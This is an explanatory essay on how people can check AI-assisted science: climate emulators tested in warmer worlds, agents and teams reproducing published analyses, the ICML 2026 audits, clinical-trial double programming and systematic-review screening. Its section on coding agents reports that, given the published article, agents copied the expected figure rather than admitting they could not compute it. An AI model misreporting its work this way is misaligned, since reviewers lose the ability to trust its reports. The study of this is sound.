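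A reader can also work out part of the sensitivity. The Earth radiates about 240 W/m² to space. A body at absolute temperature *T* radiates σ*T*⁴, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, so the Earth radiates like a body at 255 kelvin (about −18 °C, the temperature high in the atmosphere). For small changes, each extra W/m² warms it by *T*/(4 × 240), or 0.27 °C. Doubling CO2 would therefore warm the planet by about 1 °C if nothing else changed.

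The rest of the 3 °C comes from feedbacks, changes caused by warming that lead to further warming. For each degree of warming, air can hold 6 to 7% more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas. Melting ice exposes darker ground and sea, which absorb more sunlight. Clouds are the most uncertain feedback because they both reflect sunlight and trap heat. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gave a best estimate of 3 °C for a doubling and a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. This range corresponds to a sensitivity of roughly 0.7 to 1.1 °C per W/m².

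None of these inputs requires machine learning, but all of them rest on other people's work. The 5.35 comes from detailed radiation calculations that use laboratory measurements of how CO2 absorbs infrared light. The concentrations come from air samples and, for earlier centuries, from air trapped in ice. The 0.8 is based on combined evidence from recent warming, ice ages and physical models. A person who does the sum on paper can check that the conclusion follows from the inputs and see that the sensitivity contributes far more uncertainty than the forcing.

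The formula also gives a rough check on Callendar's estimate. Ice cores indicate that CO2 rose from about 291 to 308 parts per million between 1880 and 1935. That rise corresponds to a forcing of 0.3 W/m² and an eventual warming of 0.24 °C, or about 0.04 °C per decade. The oceans would have delayed some of this warming, so his estimate of 0.03 °C per decade was good, even though his physics was cruder.

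### How earlier projections turned out

People can now compare older climate projections with what happened. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections*, examined 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten were consistent with the warming that thermometers later recorded.

A projection can miss because its physics is wrong or because people emit more or less than the modellers assumed. The middle scenario that James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988 projected faster warming than occurred, largely because it included more methane and chlorofluorocarbons than the atmosphere later contained. When Hausfather and colleagues allowed for such differences, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

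This record is good evidence for the physics, and the projections used no machine learning. It covers only the warming so far, about 1 °C over the period examined, and some feedbacks could behave differently at 3 °C. The record also supports physical models in particular, so it doesn't support a learned model merely because that model produces similar maps.

### What machine learning replaces in a climate model

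A physical climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes, often about 100 km wide, and calculates how air, heat and water move between them. Clouds are much smaller than the boxes, so modellers represent them with simplified formulas. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) reviews how machine learning can replace these formulas, or most of the model.

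| Type of model | What the network does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical model with learned parts | Represents selected small-scale processes, such as cloud turbulence or snow | CliMA, from a group led by the California Institute of Technology |
| Hybrid | Represents all the small-scale processes, while physical equations move the air | Google's NeuralGCM |
| Emulator | Replaces nearly the whole atmospheric model and advances the weather six hours at a time | ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI |

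ACE2's main attraction is its speed. It runs about 130 times faster than the physical model it imitates and uses about 700 times less energy per simulated year. Scientists could use it to simulate thousands of possible years and count rare heatwaves, which would take too much computing with most physical models.

So far, though, very little of the evidence behind official projections depends on such systems. Carbon Brief's *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science* explains that the IPCC's reports draw on the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling centres run the same experiments and compare results. Its models simulate the physics, chemistry and biology of the air, land and oceans. More than 30 centres should contribute to the current seventh phase, CMIP7.

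Some CMIP7 models may contain learned parts. A 2025 Gordon Research Conferences programme included a talk on a prototype hybrid of the German model ICON for CMIP7. Pure emulators are further from entering CMIP. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) reports the first results of a comparison project for AI climate models, which gave every model the historical sea temperatures as an input. To enter CMIP, a model must also simulate the ocean's response, and the project has left those experiments to later phases.

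The word "emulator" can make the IPCC look more dependent on AI than it is. A report on a 2026 workshop describes emulators such as FaIR as central to the IPCC's last assessment and says that the next one will also use them (CMIP, 2026). FaIR is a small set of equations for the carbon cycle and global temperature, which scientists adjust to match the large physical models. This is ordinary computing, like fitting a straight line to data.

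Local projections may come to depend on machine learning sooner than global ones. The workshop report mentions a neural network that can predict a century of daily snow gain and melting in Antarctica after training on 20 years of a simulation. A city planning flood defences may therefore rely on a local rainfall projection made partly with AI, even if the global temperature behind it came from a physical model.

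### Reanalysis, the record that AI models learn from

Most machine-learning weather and climate models train on reanalysis, a global reconstruction of past weather. Observers have never measured every part of the atmosphere at once, so a physical weather model fills the gaps between measurements. The process repeats four steps.

1. Run the weather model forward for a few hours from the last reconstructed state.
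2. Compare the result with readings from stations, ships, aircraft, balloons and satellites.
3. Move the result towards the readings, giving more weight to whichever is likely to be more accurate.
4. Start the next short forecast from the corrected state.

Suppose the forecast for one place is 10 °C with a typical error of 1 °C, and a thermometer there reads 12 °C with a typical error of 0.5 °C. Each value is usually weighted by one divided by the square of its error, which gives 1 for the forecast and 4 for the thermometer. The reconstructed temperature is the weighted average, (10 + 4 × 12)/5, or 11.6 °C. Where there are no readings nearby, the reconstructed temperature is almost the same as the forecast.

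A reanalysis is therefore partly measurement and partly physical calculation. Henn and colleagues compared eight models, all trained on the European reanalysis ERA5. They point out that observations poorly constrain parts of ERA5, including rainfall and some long-term trends. A flaw in ERA5 could cause the same error in all eight models, and their agreement would not reveal it. People can look for such flaws by comparing ERA5 with raw station readings or rain gauges.

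Beucler and colleagues conclude that AI changes where physical modelling is needed but doesn't remove the need for it. Top-scoring AI weather models learn from reanalysis, usually start their forecasts from a state estimated with help from a physical model, and are scored against reanalysis. Some newer systems learn directly from observations, but even these use data products that contain physical modelling.

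Reanalysis also depends on governments continuing to pay for measurements. In 2025 the short-staffed US National Weather Service suspended or reduced balloon launches at several stations. Satellites can make up some of the loss, but balloons carry thermometers through the air, so their readings can be used to check satellite estimates. Each missed launch leaves a permanent gap in the balloon record.

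### Why a good forecast does not make a good projection

Forecasters find out within days whether a weather forecast was right, and a model that runs every day soon has thousands of results. These are blind tests, like those in CASP, because nobody knows tomorrow's weather. A projection for 2100 will have only one result, long after governments have had to act on it.

A forecast starts from today's weather and describes the weather on a particular day, whereas a projection describes how averages and extremes will change as greenhouse gases, pollution and land use change. Beucler and colleagues show that a version of ACE2 with a smaller error over a few days doesn't necessarily have a smaller error over several years. A tiny bias that hardly affects a forecast for later this week can build up over thousands of steps.

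The largest difference is that the future climate lies outside the training data. Rathkopf warns that trust based only on a track record may collapse there. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) finds that a very large share of research on machine-learning climate emulators includes no test outside the training conditions, and that most studies that do test on other climates report worse performance.

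Physical models have a version of the same problem. Nobody can verify them against a climate that has not happened, and they give different estimates of how strongly the planet will respond. Their cloud formulas also contain numbers that modellers adjusted to fit today's climate. But the laws of air movement and energy conservation will be the same in 2100, so there is a known reason for at least part of a physical model to apply then.

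### Testing learned models in warmer worlds

Scientists can test a model by warming its oceans by a few degrees and checking whether its atmosphere responds plausibly. For example, land should warm more than the sea because dry ground has less water to evaporate. Since nobody can measure the weather of 2100 yet, scientists usually compare the response with that of a physical model.

Zhang and Merlis (2025), in *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models*, tried this on three systems trained on reanalysis. Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, tested NeuralGCM in more detail. Henn and colleagues included the experiment in their comparison. Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, then tried to fix the faults in earlier ACE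 models.

| Warming of the oceans | Learned models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C (Zhang and Merlis) | NeuralGCM, ACE2 and NVIDIA's cBottle | Rainfall rose by about 3% per degree, as in physical models. NeuralGCM warmed the land more than the sea, while ACE2 cooled parts of the land |
| 2 and 4 °C (Henn and colleagues) | Eight models | Three cooled the land and two left out its extra warming. The rest, including NeuralGCM, came closer to the physical model |
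| 1 to 4 °C (Chen and colleagues) | NeuralGCM | Average temperature and rainfall were similar to those of physical models, but the upper atmosphere responded differently |
| 4 °C (Clark and colleagues) | ACE, retrained on more varied simulations | The typical error in the pattern of warming was 0.22 °C |

Some faults did not show up in the averages. The rainfall in cBottle looked reasonable, but Zhang and Merlis found that its simulated planet absorbed more energy than it lost as the oceans warmed. Such a planet would keep heating without limit. A person can spot this error without a second AI model by comparing the energy coming in with the energy going out.

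ACE2's failures arise because CO2 and sea temperature rose together in the historical record, so a network trained on that record can't separate their effects on air temperature. Suppose both rise by one unit and the air warms by 1 °C. In one network, the sea might account for 90% of the warming and CO2 for 10%. In another, the shares might be reversed, and both networks would fit the past perfectly. If someone then runs them with the sea four units warmer and CO2 unchanged, the first predicts 3.6 °C of warming and the second 0.4 °C.

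When scientists gave an ACE2 model the real sea temperatures but held CO2 at its 1979 level, its global air temperature rose by only about 0.3 °C between 1980 and 2020, far less than in the physical model it was imitating. Another version, ACE2-SOM, failed when scientists suddenly quadrupled CO2. Its atmosphere reached a new equilibrium within about 90 days, although the ocean had barely begun to warm, and the model did not conserve energy.

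Clark and colleagues fixed much of this by changing the training data. They ran nine short simulations with a physical model in which the sea warmed steadily while CO2 jumped at random every 30 days, so the network could learn the two effects separately. The retrained emulator reproduced both experiments well. It still had unexplained faults, such as a sudden surface warming of 1.6 °C over about eight years in one of four 1,000-year runs with constant CO2.

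The repair also shows how much emulators depend on physical models. A physical model produced both the new training data and the answers used for scoring. The 0.22 °C error therefore measures how far the emulator is from that model, and any mistake in how the model simulates clouds would pass to the emulator without affecting the score.

### Right trends for the wrong reasons

Learned models can also match the past without responding to the right causes. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (Baxter, Rucker and colleagues, 2026) compared the models from Henn's project with reanalysis and physical models for 1981 to 2014. All the models received the historical sea temperatures, which makes the test much easier than a projection.

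Land warmed by 0.96 °C over the period in the reanalysis and by an average of 0.90 °C in the physical models. The central 90% of physical simulations lay between 0.63 and 1.06 °C. For the AI models, the range was −0.28 to 1.18 °C, more than three times as wide, even though these years were in their training data. The best AI models did as well as the physical ones, and a projection from one of these AI models would look quite convincing.

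However, a model can match the trend for the wrong reason. Most of the AI models cooled the stratosphere, as CO2 does in reality, even though the project's rules excluded CO2 and ozone from their inputs. They had presumably learned from the training data that the stratosphere is colder when the sea is warmer, but the warmer sea doesn't cause the cooling. Henn and colleagues explain that the project left out CO2 because it rises steadily, so a network can use it to infer the date and memorise when events such as a major El Niño happened.

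Baxter and colleagues found a sign of memorising anyway. Winds high above the equator reverse direction roughly every 14 months. cBottle was the only model to reproduce this cycle, and it followed the real one only during the years covered by its training data.

This matters most for claims about causes. Cooling in the stratosphere is evidence that CO2 caused the warming only if the cooling depends on CO2. A model that produces the cooling without CO2 can't support that argument, however closely it matches the measurements. Emulators may also leave out other causes. The ones tested in *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory* (2026) received no information about volcanoes, ozone or aerosols (fine particles that cool the planet by reflecting sunlight), so nobody could use them to find out how much warming aerosols have offset.

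Learned models sometimes match measurements better than physical models do. Physical models overestimate recent warming high above the tropics by almost a factor of two, and Baxter and colleagues found that versions of NeuralGCM and ACE2 came closer to the reanalysis. But when they held CO2 constant in ACE2, nearly all of that warming disappeared, whereas in physical models most of it comes from the warmer sea. Balloon readings can show which model better matches past temperatures. To check whether it does so for the right physical reasons, people have to change one cause at a time and compare the response with physics they can work out independently.

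## Data analysis: people recomputing published results

Many published results come from a table of data and a program that turns the table into an estimate. If the researchers share both, other people can repeat the calculation and compare their answer with the published one. This makes data analysis easier to check than a climate projection, whose outcome isn't known yet. People can do this work with ordinary statistical software and no AI, but they increasingly use coding agents, which are language models that can open files, run programs and try again when something fails.

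### What a reproducer does

A thorough reproduction has three steps.

1. Run the original code on the original data and compare the output with the article.
2. Read the code to see whether it does what the article describes.
3. Change decisions that another competent researcher might have made differently, such as which years to include, and see how much the result moves. Researchers call this a robustness check.

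The rerun shows whether the printed numbers come from the shared files. It can reveal a typing error, a missing file or a table made from an older version of the data, but not a mistake in the code, which it repeats. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, point out that a script may also recreate a table by reading numbers the authors saved earlier, without running the experiment that produced them. A person can test for this by deleting the saved numbers and running the script again.

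A well-known case from economics shows the value of reading the code and trying alternatives. In 2010 Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported average growth of −0.1% a year in countries whose public debt exceeded 90% of GDP. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, couldn't reproduce this figure from public data and asked for the original spreadsheet. One of its formulas covered too few rows and left out five countries. In 2013 Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin recalculated the growth rate as 2.2%.

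The faulty formula accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the difference. Most of the rest came from missing years for some countries and from giving every country equal weight, so that one bad year in New Zealand counted as much as 19 years in Britain. The missing rows were clearly an error, but economists can defend more than one way of weighting countries, so changing the weights showed how much the conclusion depended on that choice.

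None of the three steps shows that the data were sound. In 2012 researchers reported that drivers gave an insurer more honest mileage figures if they signed the form at the top instead of the bottom. Rerunning the analysis would have confirmed the published result. In 2021 the blog Data Colada showed that somebody had invented the data. The distances driven were spread evenly between 0 and 50,000 miles, with none higher, whereas real drivers cluster around a typical distance and a few drive much further.

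A bar chart was enough to expose that fraud, so the data is worth checking as well as the code. But a more careful forgery, or data from a badly calibrated instrument, could pass every test of the data file. Finding those problems requires the original records or new data, and collecting new data usually costs far more than a rerun.

### A wrong merge and how to catch it

Mistakes often happen when a program combines two tables. Suppose researchers want to know whether tutoring raises test scores at two schools, North and South. A register lists who had tutoring, and a score sheet lists the results. Both schools number their pupils from 1. The correctly matched data look like this.

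| Pupil number | North: tutored? | North: score | South: tutored? | South: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 70 | Yes | 62 |
| 2 | Yes | 74 | No | 52 |
| 3 | No | 60 | Yes | 66 |
| 4 | No | 64 | No | 56 |

The four tutored pupils average 68 and the other four average 58, so the tutored pupils scored 10 points higher.

Suppose the program matches the tables by pupil number and ignores the school. Pupil 1 at North matches two scores, 70 and 62, and so does pupil 1 at South. In the merged table the tutored pupils average 64.5 and the others 61.5, a difference of only 3 points. Nothing about that estimate looks wrong, and anyone who reruns the code will get 3 again. Comparing the average of all the scores before and after the merge doesn't reveal the error either, because it is 63 both times.

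Counting the rows reveals the error, because the register has eight pupils but the merged table has 16 rows. The extra rows also make the study look twice as large as it was, which would make the wrong estimate seem more precise.

This clue doesn't appear in some software. A spreadsheet lookup typically returns the first match it finds, so if North comes first on the score sheet, every pupil at South gets the score of a pupil at North. The merged table then has eight rows, as it should, and the difference is again 3 points (68.5 − 65.5). A person can catch this version of the error by working out each school's average by hand from the score sheet. South's average is (62 + 52 + 66 + 56)/4, or 59, but in the merged table it is 67, the same as North's. Checking a single pupil also works, since pupil 3 at South scored 66 on the sheet but has 60 in the merged table.

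The same checks work for 80,000 pupils. A person can compute counts and group averages with a line or two of ordinary code, and can still trace a few pupils' records by hand.

### The 2024 experiment with 103 teams

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, tested how well researchers check published results with and without AI. At seven events between February and November 2024, they randomly assigned 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, to 103 teams. Each team received a published social science study with its data and code and had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for errors and propose two robustness checks. Two of the studies at each event contained coding errors, such as wrongly merged datasets, that the organisers knew about but had not made public.

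Some teams worked without AI, and others could use ChatGPT however they liked. AI-led teams could not read the article, the data or the code themselves, and had to pass everything to ChatGPT and follow its guidance.

| | Without AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
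| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

A major error was one that could affect the study's claims, such as a mistake in the main variable.

After adjusting for differences in team size, experience, software and event, Brodeur and colleagues estimated that AI-led teams were 59 percentage points less likely than teams without AI to reproduce the results (95% confidence interval 41 to 77). They estimated that AI-assisted teams were 2 points less likely, but the interval ran from 14 points less likely to 11 points more likely, so AI assistance could have moderately helped or hurt. AI-assisted teams found 1.02 fewer major errors than teams without AI (0.30 to 1.74), and AI-led teams found 1.34 fewer (0.66 to 2.02). The differences in minor errors were small enough to be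 due to chance.

The AI-led teams' reproduction rate was too far below the other teams' to be a fluke. The finding that unaided teams caught more major errors than AI-assisted teams is less certain. Unaided teams found an average of 1.7 major errors, with a standard deviation of 2.6, so a few teams must have found many while others found few or none. Unaided teams that used the statistics program Stata did especially well. Without the adjustments, the difference between unaided and AI-assisted teams is only just significant (*p* = 0.049). It is also unclear why ChatGPT would have made people miss errors. They may have relied on it too much, but the experiment did not test that explanation directly.

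People without AI were not good at finding errors either. Teams missed an average of 85% of the known errors. AI-led teams missed 15 percentage points more than teams without AI, so the unaided teams probably missed about 78%. If three researchers read a study's code carefully for a day and find no mistakes, that is therefore weak evidence that it has none.

The AI-led teams' results are weak evidence of what AI can do today. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could run Python but not the R and Stata code that came with the studies, so people had to copy code and error messages back and forth. Brodeur and colleagues call the 37% a lower bound.

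The performance of the teams without AI won't go out of date in the same way. Groups of about three people usually reproduced a study's selected results in under an hour and a half, having first seen the study that morning. The task was fairly easy, because the organisers had chosen results they had already reproduced with minor changes, such as correcting file paths. The 94% is therefore not an estimate of what share of social science results people could reproduce.

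### What coding agents can now rerun

In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested two newer systems on SocSci-Repro-Bench, a benchmark of 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. The agents received the data and code but not the article, and worked without human help.

| | Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
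|---|---|---|
| Tasks answered correctly | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| Papers with every task correct | 78.0% | 35.8% |
| Tasks on which the agent could not produce a result | 0% | 17.8% |

Codex often failed because of missing software packages or file locations that existed only on the original researcher's computer. Claude Code repaired such problems every time. Agents have improved quickly at this work. On the hardest level of an earlier benchmark, CORE-Bench, the best agent scored 19% in 2024, and one scored 51% in a later evaluation. Companies have also released stronger models since Alizadeh and colleagues ran their tests.

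Claude Code's 93% success rate across tasks measures something different from the 94% success rate of teams working without AI in 2024. Apart from ten tasks with missing data or code, SocSci-Repro-Bench includes only results that came out identically when people ran the code three times. Since people had already reproduced these results, the benchmark can show how close an agent comes to matching people, but not whether it does better. It also leaves out papers whose code doesn't work, which are a large part of the problem in practice.

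The most worrying result came from the ten impossible tasks, where nobody could reproduce the finding from the materials supplied. Without the published article, both agents recognised this every time. When Alizadeh and colleagues added the article, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63% and Codex's to 90%. The agents tended to copy the expected number from the article instead of reporting that they could not calculate it, so a reader would see a successful reproduction where no calculation had taken place.

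A published answer can also influence people, so it makes sense to hide it from any person or agent reproducing the result until the calculation is finished. If an agent does the calculation, someone should also keep the code and the run log to show whether the number came from the data. Alizadeh and colleagues found that slight changes to the wording of the instructions could push agents to search for an analysis that matched the article, which is another reason to check the log.

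Judging whether a finding holds up is harder than rerunning the analysis behind it. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) criticised earlier benchmarks for assuming that every paper was reproducible. In its own tasks, an agent rates a social science paper's reproducibility on a scale from 1 to 4. The best ready-made agent was right 21.4% of the time, according to K-Dense's *Reproduction, Not Generation, Is AI's Killer App for Science*, a blog post from a company that sells AI tools for research. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. An agent engineered specially for the task scored 36.6%. Current agents would probably do better than these 2025 results.

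### The audit of ICML 2026

Agents reproduce far less outside a curated benchmark. In July 2026 SAI, a company co-founded by University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, published an audit of all 168 papers chosen for talks at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the top 0.7% of 23,918 submissions. SAI's agents downloaded the code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the results with each paper's claims.

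*OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (机器之心, 2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that SAI completed 105 reproductions. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 of them and more than 80% in only eight. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) gives the same two counts, but out of the 92 papers that had at least five testable claims. Either way, agents reproduced more than 80% of the claims in fewer than one paper in ten.

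This doesn't mean that nine-tenths of the papers were wrong, and a failed reproduction is not evidence of fraud. SAI's agents reproduced 28 to 30% of the claims in the median paper, or 42 to 50% after SAI excluded experiments that the agents had not run, had stopped early or lacked the hardware for. Other attempts failed because of missing files, incomplete instructions or outdated software. Four papers relied on models that their providers had since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly, with or without AI.

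People without AI would face many of the same obstacles, including the cost of computing. 机器之心 reports SAI's estimate that fully rerunning a paper would cost a median of $8,900 at public cloud prices. Seventeen papers would each cost more than $100,000 to rerun, including one that would cost nearly $2.2 million.

Some of the problems are much easier to confirm. One paper's main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The released version trained 6.31%, about eight times as many. As with the seeds of the NIST curves, AI did the searching but a person can check the result, in this case with a short conventional program that counts the parameters.

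A larger effort shows that a single verdict can be unreliable. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day challenge run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 of the conference's papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or disputed claim in 23%. Separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, about one in nine. Dong and colleagues report that the organisers withdrew one accusation against a paper because the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

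Dong and colleagues asked authors to explain beforehand what their code could and couldn't reproduce. They used agents to check 133 tables and figures from 36 papers at a 2026 conference. The agents failed to reproduce 85 of these results, but classified 68 of the failures as needing nothing from the authors, for example because the data were private or the full experiment would have taken too long. Three of the 48 successful checks still raised a problem that the authors needed to fix or explain. Human reviewers decided which concerns to send to the authors, and authors and reviewers eventually settled all 20 that were sent, though some results remained unreproduced.

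### Whether people still do better

If the code and data are complete, a good AI agent can now rerun most analyses on its own, so the 2024 finding that AI fails at most reproductions when it leads the work is out of date. An agent can also do this for thousands of papers that no person would have time to check.

It is less clear whether people without AI still find more serious errors, because there seems to be no newer experiment that randomly assigns teams to work with or without current agents. But agents have become much better at finding mistakes. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an agentic system to compare 100 papers from another large machine-learning conference with their code. The system reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers whose code it could retrieve, and rated 388 of them as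 medium or high severity. Eleven researchers examined 120 of the findings and judged only 1.7% to be incorrect, and 10% to be either incorrect or trivial.

This shows that the system raises few false alarms, but not how many errors it misses. 程 describes a different checker, based on GPT-5, that missed about 40% of real errors. The teams in 2024 missed far more, although they had different papers, different kinds of error and only one day. A team without AI might therefore no longer beat one that uses a current agent well.

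Even if agents find more errors, people's checks can still be useful if they catch errors that agents would miss. None of these studies measured whether they did, which matters more here than who found more. The audits also suggest an efficient way to divide the work. An agent can point to a line of code that seems wrong, and a person can confirm the error by reading that line and working through a few rows of data. People still need to choose some checks themselves, because an agent won't point to the errors it misses.

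### Two programmers for one clinical trial

Drug companies were recomputing important results long before coding agents existed. In independent double programming, two people separately write the code for a clinical trial's analysis.

1. Statisticians describe the analysis in a written plan, ideally before anyone knows which patients received the drug.
2. One programmer writes code that turns the raw data into the tables for the trial report.
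3. A second programmer writes new code from the same plan without looking at the first programmer's.
4. Ordinary software compares the two sets of results value by value, and the programmers track down the cause of any difference.

Having two programmers write the analysis independently is a stronger check than rerunning the same code. If one programmer merges two tables wrongly, the other probably won't make the same mistake, and their results will disagree. But this roughly doubles the programming, so companies often reserve it for the most important datasets and results and use lighter checks for the rest.

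Outsiders can rarely do the same with a published article, because it leaves out too much of the detail that a trial's analysis plan usually includes. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents write the analysis for social science papers from the papers themselves, and traced the failures partly to the agents' errors and partly to papers that didn't fully specify the method.

The shared plan is also the method's main weakness. If the plan in the tutoring example matched pupils by number alone, both programmers would get 3 points, and their agreement would not show that the result was correct. Programmers can also make the same mistakes when the plan is not the cause. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program, each written separately from the same description, on a million cases. Several versions failed on the same cases much more often than they would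 have if their errors had been independent.

Some programmers in the industry have tried using language models in double programming, either to draft analysis code or to write the second version, but there don't seem to be reliable public figures on how common this is. Letting AI write one version could work well if a person wrote the other without it. If both programmers accept code from the same model, the company may lose most of the independence it is paying for.

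### Regulators who re-analyse raw data

Some regulators check drug companies' analyses themselves. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires companies applying to sell a new drug to submit data on individual patients in a standard format. This lets its statisticians repeat the main analyses, test different assumptions and look at groups of patients the company did not emphasise. Japan's regulator also collects patient-level data. The European Medicines Agency has traditionally relied more on the companies' own analyses, but in 2022 it began a pilot to examine the raw data itself.

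Re-analysis can also start from the original records behind a dataset. In 2010 the FDA reviewer Thomas Marciniak read patient files from RECORD, a trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, and argued that the trial had mishandled cases in ways that favoured the drug. The trial was already controversial because patients and doctors knew who was taking rosiglitazone. The FDA required an independent re-examination, and researchers at Duke University reassessed the evidence on deaths, heart attacks and strokes. Their results, which the FDA considered in 2013, were close to the original ones. The dispute was about what had happened to the patients and how to record it, so rerunning the company's code could not have settled it.

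Regulators now use AI too. In June 2025 the FDA introduced Elsa, a language-model assistant that it said could help staff summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and write code. Little public information exists on whether its statisticians use such tools when they re-analyse a trial. Conventional statistical software is enough for the calculations, so the FDA could recompute at least the main result of each trial without AI, with modest extra effort. It would need to record where its reviewers had used AI, since otherwise nobody could tell later whether the company's analysis and the FDA's had relied on the same model.

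Even a regulator's re-analysis can't detect an invented patient whose data look realistic, so the FDA also sends inspectors to some of the hospitals and clinics that ran a trial. They compare the submitted data with the patients' medical records, which is slow but requires no AI.

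## Literature reviews: finding and reading the evidence without AI

A single trial rarely settles a medical question, so doctors and regulators usually rely on a systematic review, which gathers all the relevant studies using a method fixed in advance and combines their results. People did this entirely by hand for decades and still can, but it is slow. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) notes that a review can often take more than a year, and cites a 2022 survey in which 89% of reviewers and guideline developers had used an automation tool. Even a team that uses no AI may now read papers that contain AI-written text, invented references or made-up results.

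### The steps of a systematic review

Suppose a team wants to know whether a drug shortens hospital stays.

| Step | What people do | What AI can do | How to check the AI by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Decide which patients, treatments and outcomes count, and register the plan | Suggest questions and draft the plan | Compare the finished review with the registered plan |
| Search | Run a list of search terms in several databases | Suggest terms, or search from a plain-language request | Rerun the search and see whether it finds studies already known to be relevant |
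| Screening | Two people separately read the abstracts, then the full articles, and settle their disagreements | Rank the records, or replace one or both readers | Read the records the AI excluded |
| Data extraction | Copy the numbers from each article into a form | Fill in the form | Compare the form with the article |
| Judging bias | Answer set questions, such as whether chance decided who got the drug | Answer the same questions | Judge the studies before seeing the AI's answers |
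| Synthesis | Pool the results and write the conclusions | Write the code and draft the text | Recompute the pooled result in a spreadsheet |

Mistakes in searching and screening are the hardest to notice because a missed study does not appear in the finished review, whereas anyone can check a copied number against the article. A review screened by an AI model is not an AI-free check, because the model selected the evidence.

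A conventional database search returns every record that meets its conditions, so two people who run the same search on the same day get the same list. AI search tools are less predictable. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, a digest of research on such tools, reports that the tool Elicit found fewer of the relevant studies than the searches in completed reviews, and that its output varied when people repeated a search. Even a conventional search can depend on machine learning, because the US National Library of Medicine now uses a neural network to assign subject headings to articles in PubMed, its medical database. An AI-free search should therefore also look for words in titles and abstracts.

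### What a missed study can cost

Recall, which medical researchers usually call sensitivity, is the share of all relevant studies that a screener keeps. Precision is the share of the kept records that are relevant. If a search returns 10,000 records, of which 40 are relevant, and an AI system keeps 200 records, including 38 of the relevant ones, its recall is 38/40, or 95%, and its precision is 38/200, or 19%. People then have to read and reject 162 irrelevant records, and they won't know that the system missed two relevant studies.

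Suppose the 38 trials that the system kept had 100 patients each and found that the drug shortened hospital stays by 0.8 days on average. The two lost trials had 3,100 patients each and found no effect. If the length of stay varies equally in all the trials, the pooled result is the average weighted by the number of patients. With all 40 trials it is

(3,800 × 0.8 + 6,200 × 0) / 10,000 = 0.3 days.

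The table gives 95% confidence intervals for stays with a standard deviation of 10 days.

| Trials pooled | Patients | Days saved | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 38 that the AI kept | 3,800 | 0.8 | 0.2 to 1.4 |
| All 40 | 10,000 | 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.7 |

The first result suggests that the drug works, while the second is compatible with no effect. The difference would be smaller with pooling methods that give small trials more weight. Losing two of the small trials instead would have changed the result by only about 0.01 days. Recall would be 95% in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the missing studies matter.

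Checking a random sample of the excluded records is not much help here. The sample of 300 described earlier can show that an error rate is probably below 1%, but in this example two wrong exclusions among 9,800 records (0.02%) changed the conclusion. Such a sample would miss both trials 94% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, people would have to read about 7,600 of the excluded records, so they might as well read them all. At a minute per abstract, one person could screen all 10,000 records in about 167 hours.

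Looking for the missing studies in other places takes less effort. The team can search the public registries where researchers record trials before starting them, and read the reference lists of earlier reviews and of the studies it has already found. Large trials are the most likely to change the result and also the easiest to find this way.

### Comparing AI with human reviewers

Tahmasebi and colleagues cite research suggesting that about 15% of the data items people extract in manual reviews contain errors. Most of these errors are minor, such as wrong rounding.

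*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* compared a system called otto-SR with graduate-level researchers. The screening test used 32,357 records from five reviews, and the extraction test used 4,495 data points from 495 studies.

| | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant studies kept (recall) | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Irrelevant records excluded | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data points extracted correctly | 93.1% | 79.7% |

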